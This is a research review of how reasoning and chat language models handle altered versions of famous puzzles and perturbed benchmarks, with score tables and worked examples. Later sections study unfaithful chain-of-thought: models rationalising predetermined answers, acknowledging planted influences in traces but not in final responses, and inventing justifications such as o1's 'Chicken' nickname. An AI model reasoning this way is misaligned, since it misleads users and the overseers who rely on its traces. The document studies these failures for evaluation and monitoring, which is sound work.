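*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) examined whether reasoning harms a conversational quality called "warm restraint". Comparisons between separately trained reasoning and chat models suggested large losses. But switching on reasoning in 11 models, without changing their weights, made none significantly worse and three significantly better. The task doesn't involve puzzles, but any study that compares separate models could similarly mistake other differences between them for an effect of reasoning.

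Comparing Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on and off can't show what reasoning *training* does, because the model has had that training in both modes. With the mode off, it solved 67.7% of the puzzles, more than twice the score of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older model of the same size without such training. Newer data may account for much of that gap, but the result counts somewhat against the view that reasoning training damages a model in general. The on/off pairs support a narrower claim, that writing long reasoning made some of these models worse on these questions.

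Testing the broader claim requires comparing a model before and after reasoning training. In the main results, QwQ and R1 come closest to allowing this. Their comparisons with their counterparts give conflicting results on the puzzles, although both score lower than their counterparts on the mathematics. Jang and colleagues also tested smaller models derived from Qwen2.5. At 1.5 billion parameters, two reasoning-trained versions scored 33.8% and 37.5% on the altered AIME problems, against 24.6% for the ordinary model. At 14 billion, the ordinary model scored 48.5% and the reasoning model 29.0%, but that reasoning model was ThinkPRM, which was trained to grade the steps of a solution, so this comparison is a poor test of solving.

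### Why other studies favour the reasoning models

The obvious way to reconcile ReasoningTrap with Malek and colleagues and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues is to say that they compared different models. That is true of o3 and GPT-4o, but it can't be the whole explanation, because three models appear in both ReasoningTrap and the collection by Malek and colleagues, and their order changes:

| Model | Trivialised puzzles, Malek and colleagues | ReasoningTrap puzzles |
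|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.8% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 48.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 19.6% | 48.4% |

R1 goes from 11 points ahead of Claude to 23 points behind, and its 40-point lead over GPT-4o shrinks to two. Something in the questions, prompts or marking must explain these changes.

One possible explanation is the choice of questions, which can favour one kind of model. The puzzles chosen by Malek and colleagues may have favoured newer models such as R1 over older ones such as GPT-4o. In *DNR Bench*, Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) chose questions that worked against reasoning models. They wanted prompts that make these models deliberate needlessly, such as questions about documents that don't exist, and looked for ones that drew much longer responses from them than from an ordinary model. On the 150 prompts, GPT-4o scored 59%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking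 mode 40%, and R1 less than 1%. R1's score is hard to take at face value, because the scores cover only what a model managed within 1,000 tokens. When R1 was told what was expected, its score on the questions about nonexistent documents rose from 0% to 100%.

The studies also agree more than their headline scores suggest. Malek and colleagues counted the wrong answers that reproduced the original puzzle's solution almost exactly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, gave 14 of these in 97 puzzles, while o1 gave 22 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 20. So the two reasoning-trained models got more puzzles right overall, yet fell into wholesale repetition of the original more often than this particular ordinary one. (GPT-4o did so 31 times.)

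### Doubts about the questions and their answers

A more basic flaw in ReasoningTrap is that some of the official answers to its math problems are wrong. The paper prints six of the altered competition problems, and three are faulty.

One problem is to find every real x that satisfies (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, given that x is not 1. The official answer is 3 or −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only solution is 3. Another is to assign the numbers 1 to 9 to nine letters, with a to f being consecutive integers, and find the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi). The official answer is 1/36, but using 1 to 6 for the first six letters gives a smaller value, (2 × 3 × 5 − 1 × 4 × 6)/(7 × 8 × 9) = 6/504 = 1/84. The third is to find the least possible value of a + b, where b can be any number greater than 1. No least value exists, because b can always be closer to 1.

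Six printed examples are too few to estimate the error rate in all 84. But faulty reference answers would help explain why no model in the main comparison scored above 54% on either set of altered problems, even though many of the added conditions make the problem easier. The marking could also lower scores, because the reference answers include expressions such as 264(√749 − 7)/√851, which a model could write correctly in several forms, and a program looking for an exact match may accept only one. Oddly, o4-mini solved the questions during filtering but later got no more than a quarter of the altered AIME problems right at any effort setting.

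Such errors lower every model's score, but they most affect a model that works carefully enough to find the true answer. In the first example, a solver who forgets to check the denominator is marked correct. This could explain part of the gap between modes on the mathematics problems, though nobody has re-marked the responses to find out how much.

The puzzles have simpler answers and are safer in that respect, but grading them can still go wrong. One asks how to measure 3 gallons with jugs of 3, 5, 4 and 2 gallons. The official solution is to fill the 3-gallon jug. Filling the 5-gallon jug and pouring off 2 gallons also works, but a judge comparing that answer with the official one might well reject it. Adding "find the simplest valid solution" removes the ambiguity but changes what the question tests, since a model can then read every condition correctly and still be marked wrong for a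 longer solution. Each puzzle idea has about eight questions, so a model that mishandles one idea could lose ten points.

A preference for technical readings may also play a part. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that reasoning models tend to follow formal logic even when it leads to conclusions people would find unacceptable. Ordinary models prompted to reason step by step came closer to everyday judgement. The partly full garage requires only common sense, and ReasoningTrap also prompted its models to reason step by step when thinking was off.

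These faults don't readily explain a 30-point drop within one model, because both modes of Qwen3-32B were given the same puzzles, with the same wording and answer key. But the faults do make it unsafe to treat 30 points as the typical drop that reasoning causes on altered questions, and the drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash was close to zero.

### What other on/off tests found

The environmental-science calculations described earlier were designed to prompt a textbook method that no longer applies. When each model was compared with itself on these questions, turning reasoning on narrowed the shortfall in every case, the opposite of the effect in ReasoningTrap. One difference is that the scientific problems still need substantial calculation after the model has recognised that the usual method doesn't apply, while a trivialised puzzle needs hardly any.

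*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) supports the idea that difficulty matters. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and R1 with V3, on unaltered puzzles of controlled size, allowing each side of a pair the same total number of tokens. The models without long reasoning did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds failed on the hardest. Trivialised puzzles belong with the easiest ones, where long reasoning helps little even when there is no famous original to distract the model.

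Long reasoning also affects newer models unevenly on easy tasks. *SyntaxBench* (October 2026) tested simple operations on letters and strings. Qwen3.6-27B, shown one worked example, scored 89.9% with thinking off and 81.9% with it on, while thinking made no real difference for Gemma4-31B. As in ReasoningTrap, a Qwen model lost accuracy and a Google model hardly changed, but two studies are not enough to establish a pattern.

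Among broader tests, *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to altered puzzles. It contains 1,012 requests that go against a model's training habits, such as answering ten easy questions and getting exactly five wrong. Doubao-Seed-1.6, a ByteDance model with a switchable thinking mode, did best with the mode on. The Thinking versions of two Qwen3 models also beat their Instruct versions overall, the larger one by 54.2% to 40.3% in English. Much of that lead came from the deliberately wrong answers (58.4% against 21.9%), where planning helps.

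The Thinking models mostly lose their advantage in one of the eight categories, which uses classic problems for which models have a fixed routine. In English, the larger Thinking model scored 40.3% and its Instruct counterpart 46.8%, while the smaller Thinking model scored 47.6% and its Instruct counterpart 38.1%. In Chinese, both Thinking models were ahead, by six and ten points. With 77 questions in each language, differences of this size could easily be chance. The Thinking models did much worse than the Instruct models on flawed questions, such as a multiple-choice sum whose answer is 1,520 but whose options run from 1,516 to 1,519. In English, the larger Thinking model pointed out the flaw 5.9% of the time, and its Instruct counterpart 34.8%.

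Reasoning looks less helpful in studies of ordinary instructions. *When Thinking Fails* tested more than 20 models and found that step-by-step reasoning made them follow instructions less accurately overall. Reasoning sometimes helped with formatting and exact wording, but it also led models to neglect simple constraints or add unnecessary content. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Li and colleagues) found that models that reason better about mathematics often follow the user's directions less well. An added condition in a competition problem is in effect an instruction, so these results are consistent with the ReasoningTrap losses, although neither study tests models on problems with a familiar but wrong answer.

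It isn't settled whether long reasoning helps a model understand the question. The Qwen3 models' p-scores on the puzzles suggest that it does, but other results suggest otherwise. *IndustryCode* (2026) sorted the errors that Doubao-1.6 made when writing industrial software. Turning thinking on cut reasoning failures from 11.8% to 0.8% but raised misinterpretations of the problem from 15.0% to 30.4%. On the ReasoningTrap mathematics, Qwen3-32B's p-score also fell with thinking on, from 90.8% to 76.8% on the AIME problems and from 85.9% to 75.5% on the MATH500 problems. The pattern of noticing the change and then answering wrongly therefore describes the puzzle results well, but on the mathematics the judge also found that more responses missed the change altogether with thinking on.

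## How a reasoning trace notices the change and argues it away

Accuracy scores show how often a model gets altered puzzles wrong, but finding where it goes wrong requires reading its responses. Researchers who did so found some responses that ignored the edit and others that stated the changed condition correctly, then gave a reason for setting it aside. They also found right answers whose reasoning applied to the original puzzle.

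OpenAI hides o1's reasoning trace, so the o1 examples below are explanations the model wrote for the user after it finished reasoning. These explanations may differ from what the trace contained.

### Four ways of handling an edit

The simplest failure is to miss the edit. In Tversky and Kahneman's "Linda problem", Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? The answer is a bank teller, because two things together can't be more probable than one of them alone. Malek and colleagues added a sentence saying that Linda is active in the feminist movement and removed the bank teller part from the second option, which made that option certain. o1 still chose the bank teller, on the grounds that extra conditions never make an event more likely. It listed the options of the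 "classic form" but did not compare them with the ones in the question.

Avena and colleagues noticed that stronger models sometimes name the famous source of a puzzle even when rewording has disguised it. In the Linda problem, o1 recognised the source and also reused its answer, though recognising the source could instead help a model look for differences.

A model can also notice the edit and take it into account. In Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, every mature pair produces another pair each month, and the solver must work out how the population grows. In the altered version from Jang and colleagues, the first pair is permanently infertile. A model without long reasoning concluded that the population would stay the same because there would be no offspring.

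Sometimes a model reaches the right answer only after a false start. In the best-known case, R1-Zero stopped partway through an ordinary mathematics problem and wrote "Wait... let's re-evaluate step-by-step". *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) uses this case to illustrate how a model corrects itself within a trace, in which one approach fails, the model writes a phrase like this, and a different approach leads to the right answer. The same kind of correction would also work for a response that had started on the wrong version of a puzzle.

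Responses are odder when the model notices the edit and explains it away. An old riddle asks how many ducks are in a line if two are ahead of another, two are behind another and one is in the middle. The answer is three. Malek and colleagues changed the riddle to put two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, which makes five ducks. o1 still answered three, explaining that the chicken was really one of the ducks and was nicknamed "Chicken".

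Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has no long-reasoning mode, did something similar with a river-crossing puzzle. Four people and their supplies weigh 290 kg, and the edit raises the boat's limit from 100 kg to 300 kg, so one trip is enough. Claude added up the weights and noted that the total was under the limit. It then wrote that they couldn't all go at once "because the boat can only carry 300kg", and planned five crossings.

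The remaining possibility is that a model reaches the right answer using the original puzzle's reasoning. The clearest example is o1's answer to the chameleon puzzle, and the mathematics is short enough to check.

### The chameleon puzzle worked through

The original has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and each meeting between two colours lowers both of their counts by one and raises the third by two. The usual way to prove that they can never all match is to find an invariant, a quantity that no meeting can change. o1 used this one:

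S = (P + 2Y) mod 3

P and Y are the numbers of purple and yellow chameleons, and "mod 3" means the remainder after division by three. If a purple meets a yellow, P and Y both fall by 1, so P + 2Y falls by 3 and its remainder stays the same. If a yellow meets a maroon, P rises by 2 and Y falls by 1, so P + 2Y doesn't change. If a purple meets a maroon, P falls by 1 and Y rises by 2, so P + 2Y rises by 3, which also keeps the remainder the same.

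In the original puzzle, P + 2Y starts at 13 + 30 = 43, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. There are 45 chameleons, so P + 2Y would be 45 if they were all purple, 90 if they were all yellow, and 0 if they were all maroon. Each of these leaves a remainder of 0. Since the remainder can't change, the chameleons can never all be one colour.

The altered puzzle starts with 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, so P + 2Y is 45 and S is 0. If all 47 were purple, S would be 2; if all were yellow, it would be 1; and if all were maroon, it would be 0. o1 worked this out and correctly concluded that maroon is the only colour they could all share.

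o1 wrongly treated this as proof that they can all become maroon. A matching invariant shows only that this argument doesn't rule out the result. If there are only three chameleons, all purple, S is 0, just as it is for three maroon ones, but they can never turn maroon because no two chameleons of different colours can meet. o1 left out the step that proves the result, which is that all 47 become maroon if each of the 15 purple chameleons meets a different one of the 15 yellow ones.

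Gemini 1.5 Pro, without long reasoning, took much the same approach as o1 but got the wrong answer. It tracked the remainder of each colour's count, then wrote that an all-maroon population would leave a remainder of 1. But 47 leaves a remainder of 2, which is consistent with the starting position. Without that error, its argument would have allowed an all-maroon population, as o1's did. The models' answers differed because of arithmetic that the altered puzzle doesn't require. Neither model mentioned that two of the groups were now equal.

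### How often each outcome occurs

Malek and colleagues counted how many answers to their 97 trivialised puzzles contained wrong or unnecessary material recalled from the original puzzle or its solution. They left out o3 and R1, which often gave only a final answer.

| Model | Long reasoning | Answers with recalled material | Correct | Wrong, nearly identical to the original solution | Wrong in another way |
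|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 34 | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| o1 | Yes | 38 | 6 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Switched off | 41 | 4 | 14 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 56 | 2 | 25 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 59 | 6 | 36 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 63 | 12 | 26 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | No | 76 | 13 | 31 | 32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 80 | 7 | 40 | 33 |

(The three categories for Gemini 2.0 Flash add up to 58, one short of the paper's total.)

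The two reasoning-trained models gave the fewest answers containing recalled material, mainly because they made fewer mistakes. Recalled material appeared in 32 of o1's 39 wrong answers and 63 of GPT-4o's 78, or about four in five for both.

Anyone who grades only final answers will miss the cases in the "correct" column. GPT-4o got 19 of the puzzles right, and 13 of those answers contained something from the original puzzle. o1 got 58 right, and 6 of those did. Some of these answers may contain only a needless remark, so the figures are an upper limit on how many correct answers relied on reasoning from the original.

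These counts don't separate missing an edit from noticing it and carrying on regardless. The p-score, which estimates how many responses took in the conditions, gives a rough way of doing so for Qwen3-32B. As the on/off comparison showed, thinking mode raised this score on the ReasoningTrap puzzles and lowered it on the mathematics. Combining the p-score with accuracy gives the share of all responses that failed in each way:

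| Questions | Took in the conditions but answered wrongly, thinking off → on | Did not take them in and answered wrongly, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 21.6% → 59.5% | 10.7% → 3.4% |
| Altered AIME | 49.8% → 51.3% | 6.8% → 19.1% |
| Altered MATH500 | 42.5% → 49.4% | 10.4% → 20.0% |

All of the extra errors in thinking mode on the puzzles came from responses that had registered the conditions, while nearly all of those on the altered AIME problems came from responses that apparently hadn't.

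The mathematics figures may overstate how careless thinking mode was. The judge saw only the first 15 paragraphs of a trace, and in a long trace on a competition problem the model may still be trying out notation at that point.

### Reinterpreting, distrusting and skipping conditions

From traces by models such as Qwen3-32B, Jang and colleagues identified three recurring ways in which a stated condition drops out of the reasoning.

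They call one of these "interpretation overload". The model produces several readings of a sentence that needs only one, and may switch between them. In the rabbit puzzle, a reasoning-trained model dismissed the literal meaning of "permanently infertile" as trivial and decided that the rabbits must be temporarily infertile, which brought back the Fibonacci sequence. The model seems to have assumed that nobody would ask such an easy question. That assumption is usually safe for mathematics problems, but the trivialised puzzles are designed to violate it.

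In "input distrust", the model treats the question as if it contains a typing error, a bad translation or some other fault. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. One altered prompt included the sentence "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem". The model treated that sentence as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

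With "partial instruction attention", the model works from some of the conditions and neglects the rest, tending to favour whatever comes last or stands out most. A sock puzzle from Malek and colleagues seems to fit. A man in the dark has blue, black and red socks, with no difference between left and right, and wants one sock for each foot. He needs only two socks, since they don't have to match, but o1 answered four, the number that guarantees two of the same colour. Malek and colleagues traced its solution to a different sock puzzle from the one they had altered.

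The categories overlap. A model that reads "permanently" as "temporarily" has both reinterpreted the word and rejected it. The categories are useful because a monitor can look for them without knowing the answer. A claim in the trace that the question must contain a typo is a warning sign even on an unsolved problem.

### Measuring the drift towards the original solution

When solutions to both versions of a question are available, Jang and colleagues use a more exact measure, the contamination ratio. They split a trace into p paragraphs and use an OpenAI embedding model to turn each paragraph into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They do the same with the original solution and the altered one. The similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

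cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs that are closer to the original solution:

contamination ratio = (1/p) × sum over i of 1[cos(r_i, r_orig) > cos(r_i, r_mod)]

Here r_i is paragraph i, r_orig is the original solution, and r_mod is the altered solution. The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If 15 paragraphs of a 50-paragraph trace are closer to the original solution, the ratio is 30%.

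p-pass@1 (accuracy among responses that understood the conditions) hardly changed up to a ratio of about 40%, then fell steeply. Apparently a model can follow the familiar solution for a fair part of a trace and still recover. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the ratio rose as the trace went on, so later paragraphs resembled the original solution more than earlier ones did. Models without long reasoning showed no such consistent pattern.

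The 40% mark does not establish a point of no return, because the measure is partly circular. A trace that finishes by writing out the original solution will contain many paragraphs that resemble it, and will also be wrong. The ratio would therefore be high in failed traces, and would rise towards their ends, even if the early paragraphs had no influence on the later ones. A better test would calculate the ratio at the same early point in every trace and check whether it predicts the final answer.

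Text similarity can also misclassify a paragraph. Suppose a model writes, "This looks like the puzzle with 13, 15 and 17 chameleons, where a remainder argument shows it's impossible, but here two groups are equal." That paragraph could easily be closer in wording to the original solution, though it contains the observation that solves the altered puzzle. The opposite error is possible if a model applies the old method to the new numbers, because those numbers can make the paragraph more similar to the new solution. The comparison also assigns every paragraph to one solution or the other, even one that only checks a multiplication.

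Length is another problem with trivialised puzzles. The reference solution for the partly full parking garage is three sentences about using an empty space, so almost any extended working will look more like the longer solution to the original puzzle, whether or not the model drew on that solution.

### Could the edit be a typing error?

A model can reasonably treat its input as unreliable, because people make mistakes when they copy out puzzles, and someone who sends a near-copy of a famous puzzle may well want the famous answer.

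Treating a changed number as a typo is usually right when accidental changes outnumber deliberate ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people type out the chameleon puzzle, and that 990 want the original while 10 have changed a number on purpose. If 2% of the 990 mistype a number in a way that changes the answer, there will be about 20 accidental changes and 10 deliberate ones. The chance that an altered copy is a mistake is then about 20/(20 + 10), or two in three. A model that answered the original would give most of the people who typed an altered copy what they wanted.

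The result depends a lot on how easily the edit could happen by accident. Typing 15 for 13 is a plausible slip, but people don't add "permanently infertile" to a puzzle about rabbits by accident. Even if one person in 100,000 did, the 990 would produce about 0.01 accidental alterations against the same 10 deliberate ones, and the chance that the edit was a mistake would drop to about one in a thousand. The sentence ruling out the Tower of Hanoi is even stronger evidence of a deliberate change, since its only purpose is to prevent the reading that the model adopted.

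Jang and colleagues also tried telling the model that the problem contained no typing errors and that it had to follow the instructions as given. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, depending on the wording. Suspecting a typo may therefore explain some of the model's failures, though the reminder to follow instructions could have helped by itself. Even with the best wording, the model scored about the same as it did with thinking off and no added statement (43.4%).

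The defence also doesn't fit some of the answers. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had taken the 300 kg limit for a misprint of 100 kg, it would have planned trips of at most 100 kg. Its plan included trips of 170 kg and 120 kg, so it solved neither puzzle. If o1 thought "chicken" was a mistake for "duck", it could have told the user, but it made up a nickname instead. A model that suspects an error can always answer the question as written and mention the suspicion, but neither model did.

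### Whether changing course helps

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro examined how often models notice that they have started with the wrong approach and change course, and whether this helps. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) with the reinforcement-learning method used for R1-Zero, and collected more than a million traces on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. GPT-4o judged whether the model had dropped one strategy for another partway through, and did not count a "wait" on its own as a change.

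Changes of strategy appeared in 6.3% of traces, and on mathematics problems those traces were correct less often. The smallest Qwen model was right in 14.4% of the traces that changed strategy and 32.7% of the others. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 28.2% and 66.1%. On crosswords, traces that changed strategy were correct more often (20.1% against 9.6%), but the difference was no longer statistically clear when comparing responses to the same clue.

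Hard problems presumably make a model both change strategy and fail more often. Comparing responses to the same problem removes that effect, and for the smallest model it shrank the gap on mathematics from 18 points to about 8. The remaining gap could still arise because models may change strategy more often when a response is going badly. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro describe the changes as symptoms of unstable reasoning. Their results for R1 are difficult to use because the paper reports strategy changes in about 5% of R1's traces in one place and at most 0.25% in another.

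Querying the smallest model a second time, with a sentence telling it to reconsider, raised its accuracy on mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected about 50,600 wrong answers and made 23,500 right answers wrong. The model could evidently do better on many of these problems, but it seldom reconsidered usefully without a prompt.

In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied newer and larger models and reached a more favourable conclusion about self-correction. They gave eleven models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the placement of characters stand for words, and divided each visible trace into steps. At each step they recorded the current candidate answers, the evidence for them and any conflict between the two. For all eleven models, the final answer was right more often than the first candidate. Qwen 3.8 Max's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.4%, as it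 corrected 22.8% of its wrong first candidates and abandoned 5.9% of its right ones.

The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared traces that changed course with traces that didn't, and those that did were often already going wrong. Guo and colleagues compared the beginning and end of the same trace. A trace that changes course may therefore end up better than it began, even if such traces do worse on average than those that stay on course.

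AhaPro also shows 2026 models noticing a problem and then failing to deal with it, on problems that have no famous original. Among traces in which a model explicitly noticed a conflict between its answer and the evidence, 33% to 67% contained no effective revision afterwards, depending on the model. Models also failed to keep 8% to 60% of the better lines of reasoning they found. Doubao 2.1 Pro did worst, losing 653 of 1,084. When the researchers removed the earlier reasoning after a model had noticed a conflict, the model was less likely to keep its wrong candidate, which suggests that its own earlier text had been holding it to that answer. However, the number of right answers rose only modestly.

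Comparisons between the models in AhaPro are less reliable. The recorded reasoning averaged about 19,200 characters per puzzle for Kimi K3 and 105 for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose recorded text was presumably a summary or a fragment. A summary may well omit conflicts that the model noticed and then disregarded.

In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in a visual test. Models had to solve spatial puzzles on a screen by clicking and dragging, with a new screenshot after each action. Humans solved 94.1% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, 32.0%. When an open-weight model formed a wrong belief about the scene early on, it rarely corrected the belief in its reasoning and instead invented evidence for it. The nickname "Chicken" is the same kind of invention, but the original error in TuringSpace was usually a misread picture, so this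 behaviour doesn't require memory of a famous puzzle.

### Whether the trace shows what produced the answer

These readings all assume that the written steps contributed to the answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if the steps it states are the ones that led the model to its conclusion. In post-hoc reasoning, the model has in effect already settled on an answer, and the text that follows justifies it. Altered puzzles seem likely to prompt this. A model that settles on "switch" as soon as it reads about three doors would still have to write some reasoning before giving that answer.

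*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced a test that cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and asks the model for its answer at that point. If the answer stops changing early on, the later sentences probably didn't determine it. According to the paper, though, reasoning written after the model has decided can still describe the real grounds for the decision.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalisation by asking comparison questions in both directions. One pair of questions was whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the correct answers are no and yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, in one of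 which it correctly reasoned from the hemispheres. It also answered no to the reversed question in 126 of 200 attempts, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

The researchers tested 4,834 such pairs, collecting ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on that whole group of questions, and the errors went in the direction of the lean.

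| Model | Long reasoning | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Switched off | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.04% |

The reasoning-trained models did far better, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved when its thinking mode was on. But raising Claude's reasoning allowance from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens made it slightly less faithful. On some questions, it declined to answer for lack of information when it had the smaller allowance, but invented reasons for a yes or a no when it had the larger one.

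Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established what causes what. Rewording a question could lead a model to recall different facts, and so to give a different answer without any rationalising. However, they found that before the reasoning began, the model's internal activity carried some information about which answer it leaned towards.

Their low rates may not apply to altered puzzles. The models in their experiment had a mild preference for yes or no, whereas a model may have seen the complete solution to a famous puzzle thousands of times. Their strict conditions would also miss a model that rationalised only now and then.

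Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested whether a model's reasoning changes when its answer does. Eight models answered factual questions, each given with a document that contradicted the truth. In one condition the document was presented as a source the user had found, and in another the model was instructed to rely on its own knowledge. This produced 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question.

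The reasoning was nearly as similar in pairs where the answer changed (0.784, where 1 is identical) as in pairs where it stayed the same (0.817). Unrelated pairs scored 0.140. In one example, a false document described the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with thinking off, accepted this once and rejected it once. Both times it wrote that he was an astronomer, co-discovered Comet Ikeya–Seki and taught the guitar.

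Comparing embeddings is too coarse a test to establish that the reasoning has no effect on the answer, though that remains possible. Two texts can state the same facts but differ in the one sentence that determines the conclusion, and their embeddings will barely differ. The contamination ratio has the same weakness. The instructions also changed between the two conditions, which gave the models a legitimate reason to draw a different conclusion from the same facts.

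The same study found that, in the three models whose internal reasoning was available, this reasoning differed more between opposite answers (similarity 0.709) than the explanations written for the user did (0.787), although most of the gap came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Jeripity Venkata also cites a test of twelve reasoning models, which acknowledged a planted influence 87.5% of the time in their traces but only 28.6% of the time in their final responses. The visible answers that Malek and colleagues marked may therefore understate how often o1 noticed an edit before explaining it away.

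Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the ReasoningTrap puzzles fell by 30 points when it wrote a long trace first, so the traces were not only justifying answers that the model would have given without them. This result conflicts with what another finding suggests about famous puzzles. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models mostly give the same answer with and without reasoning when they start with a strong belief about the question. A memorised solution looks like a strong belief, so traces on famous puzzles should be especially likely to justify an answer the model would have given anyway.

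## Rewritten benchmark questions in mathematics and medicine

Many ordinary benchmark questions, though much less famous than the Monty Hall problem, have been online for years with their solutions, so a high score may partly reflect memory. To check, researchers build perturbed benchmarks and compare a model's scores on the original and rewritten questions. The results depend heavily on how the questions are rewritten, and the best-known result, from 2024, now looks much weaker.

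### Changed names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, started from GSM8K, a set of school word problems that need only the four basic operations. One asks for the cost of a 60-minute call from a phone booth that charges $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. To turn such a question into a template, an annotator replaces its names and numbers with variables and writes the answer as a formula. For the phone call, the formula would be:

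cost = m × p₁ + (T − m) × p₂

Here T is the length of the call, m is the number of minutes at the first price, and p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The original numbers give 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. The annotator also sets a range for each variable and adds conditions, such as requiring that a division give a whole number. A program can then fill in the template as often as needed.

Mirzadeh and colleagues made 100 question templates and generated 50 versions of each. They kept the numbers close to their original sizes so that arithmetic wouldn't be the obstacle. In other sets, they added clauses to the questions, some irrelevant and some that change the answer. In a question about the price of a phone call, for example, adding a third rate after 25 minutes makes the answer $24, and then adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 makes it $18.

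| Model | Long reasoning | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Yes | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | No | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
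| Phi-3-mini | No | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions had little effect on the stronger models' scores. Smaller models' scores fell more, and Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that models match questions to patterns from their training. But each original score is based on only 100 questions. Critics proposed a statistical test that accounts for this small sample, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not significant under that test.

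A newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also lost very little accuracy. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested it on 1,000 pairs of original and rewritten questions, and its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6%. It answered only the original question correctly in 18 pairs and only the rewritten one correctly in five. Kutakh started each reply with "Let's think step by step", so the model reasoned in its visible answer, probably with thinking mode off. The rewritten questions were public before the model's training ended, so data leakage may have helped it.

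At that level of accuracy, faulty questions start to matter. Haiku 4.5 always failed one in which Pat has a 111-foot flower bed and her flowers grow 12 inches wide, with 1.5 feet between plants. She owns 17 flowers and buys the rest at $6 each. The official answer is $342, which allows one plant for every 1.5 feet and ignores the width of the flowers. If the question is read literally, the bed holds exactly 45 plants with 44 gaps between them, so she needs 28 more, for $168. The model usually answered about $162, which is one plant short but much closer to $168 than the official answer is.

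### Irrelevant clauses and the 2026 audit

*GSM-Symbolic* became famous for showing that adding one irrelevant clause to a question lowers models' accuracy (last column of the table). GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% to 63.1%. The reasoning-trained models also dropped, o1-mini by 28.5 points and o1-preview by 15.3.

In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them.

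The models may instead have treated the clause as relevant. People seldom mention the size of five kiwis unless it affects the count, and school problems seldom include unneeded numbers. Some of the clauses are also ambiguous. Another question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The official answer of $60 ignores the donation, while o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and got $39. That is probably not the intended reading, but the word "if" does suggest it.

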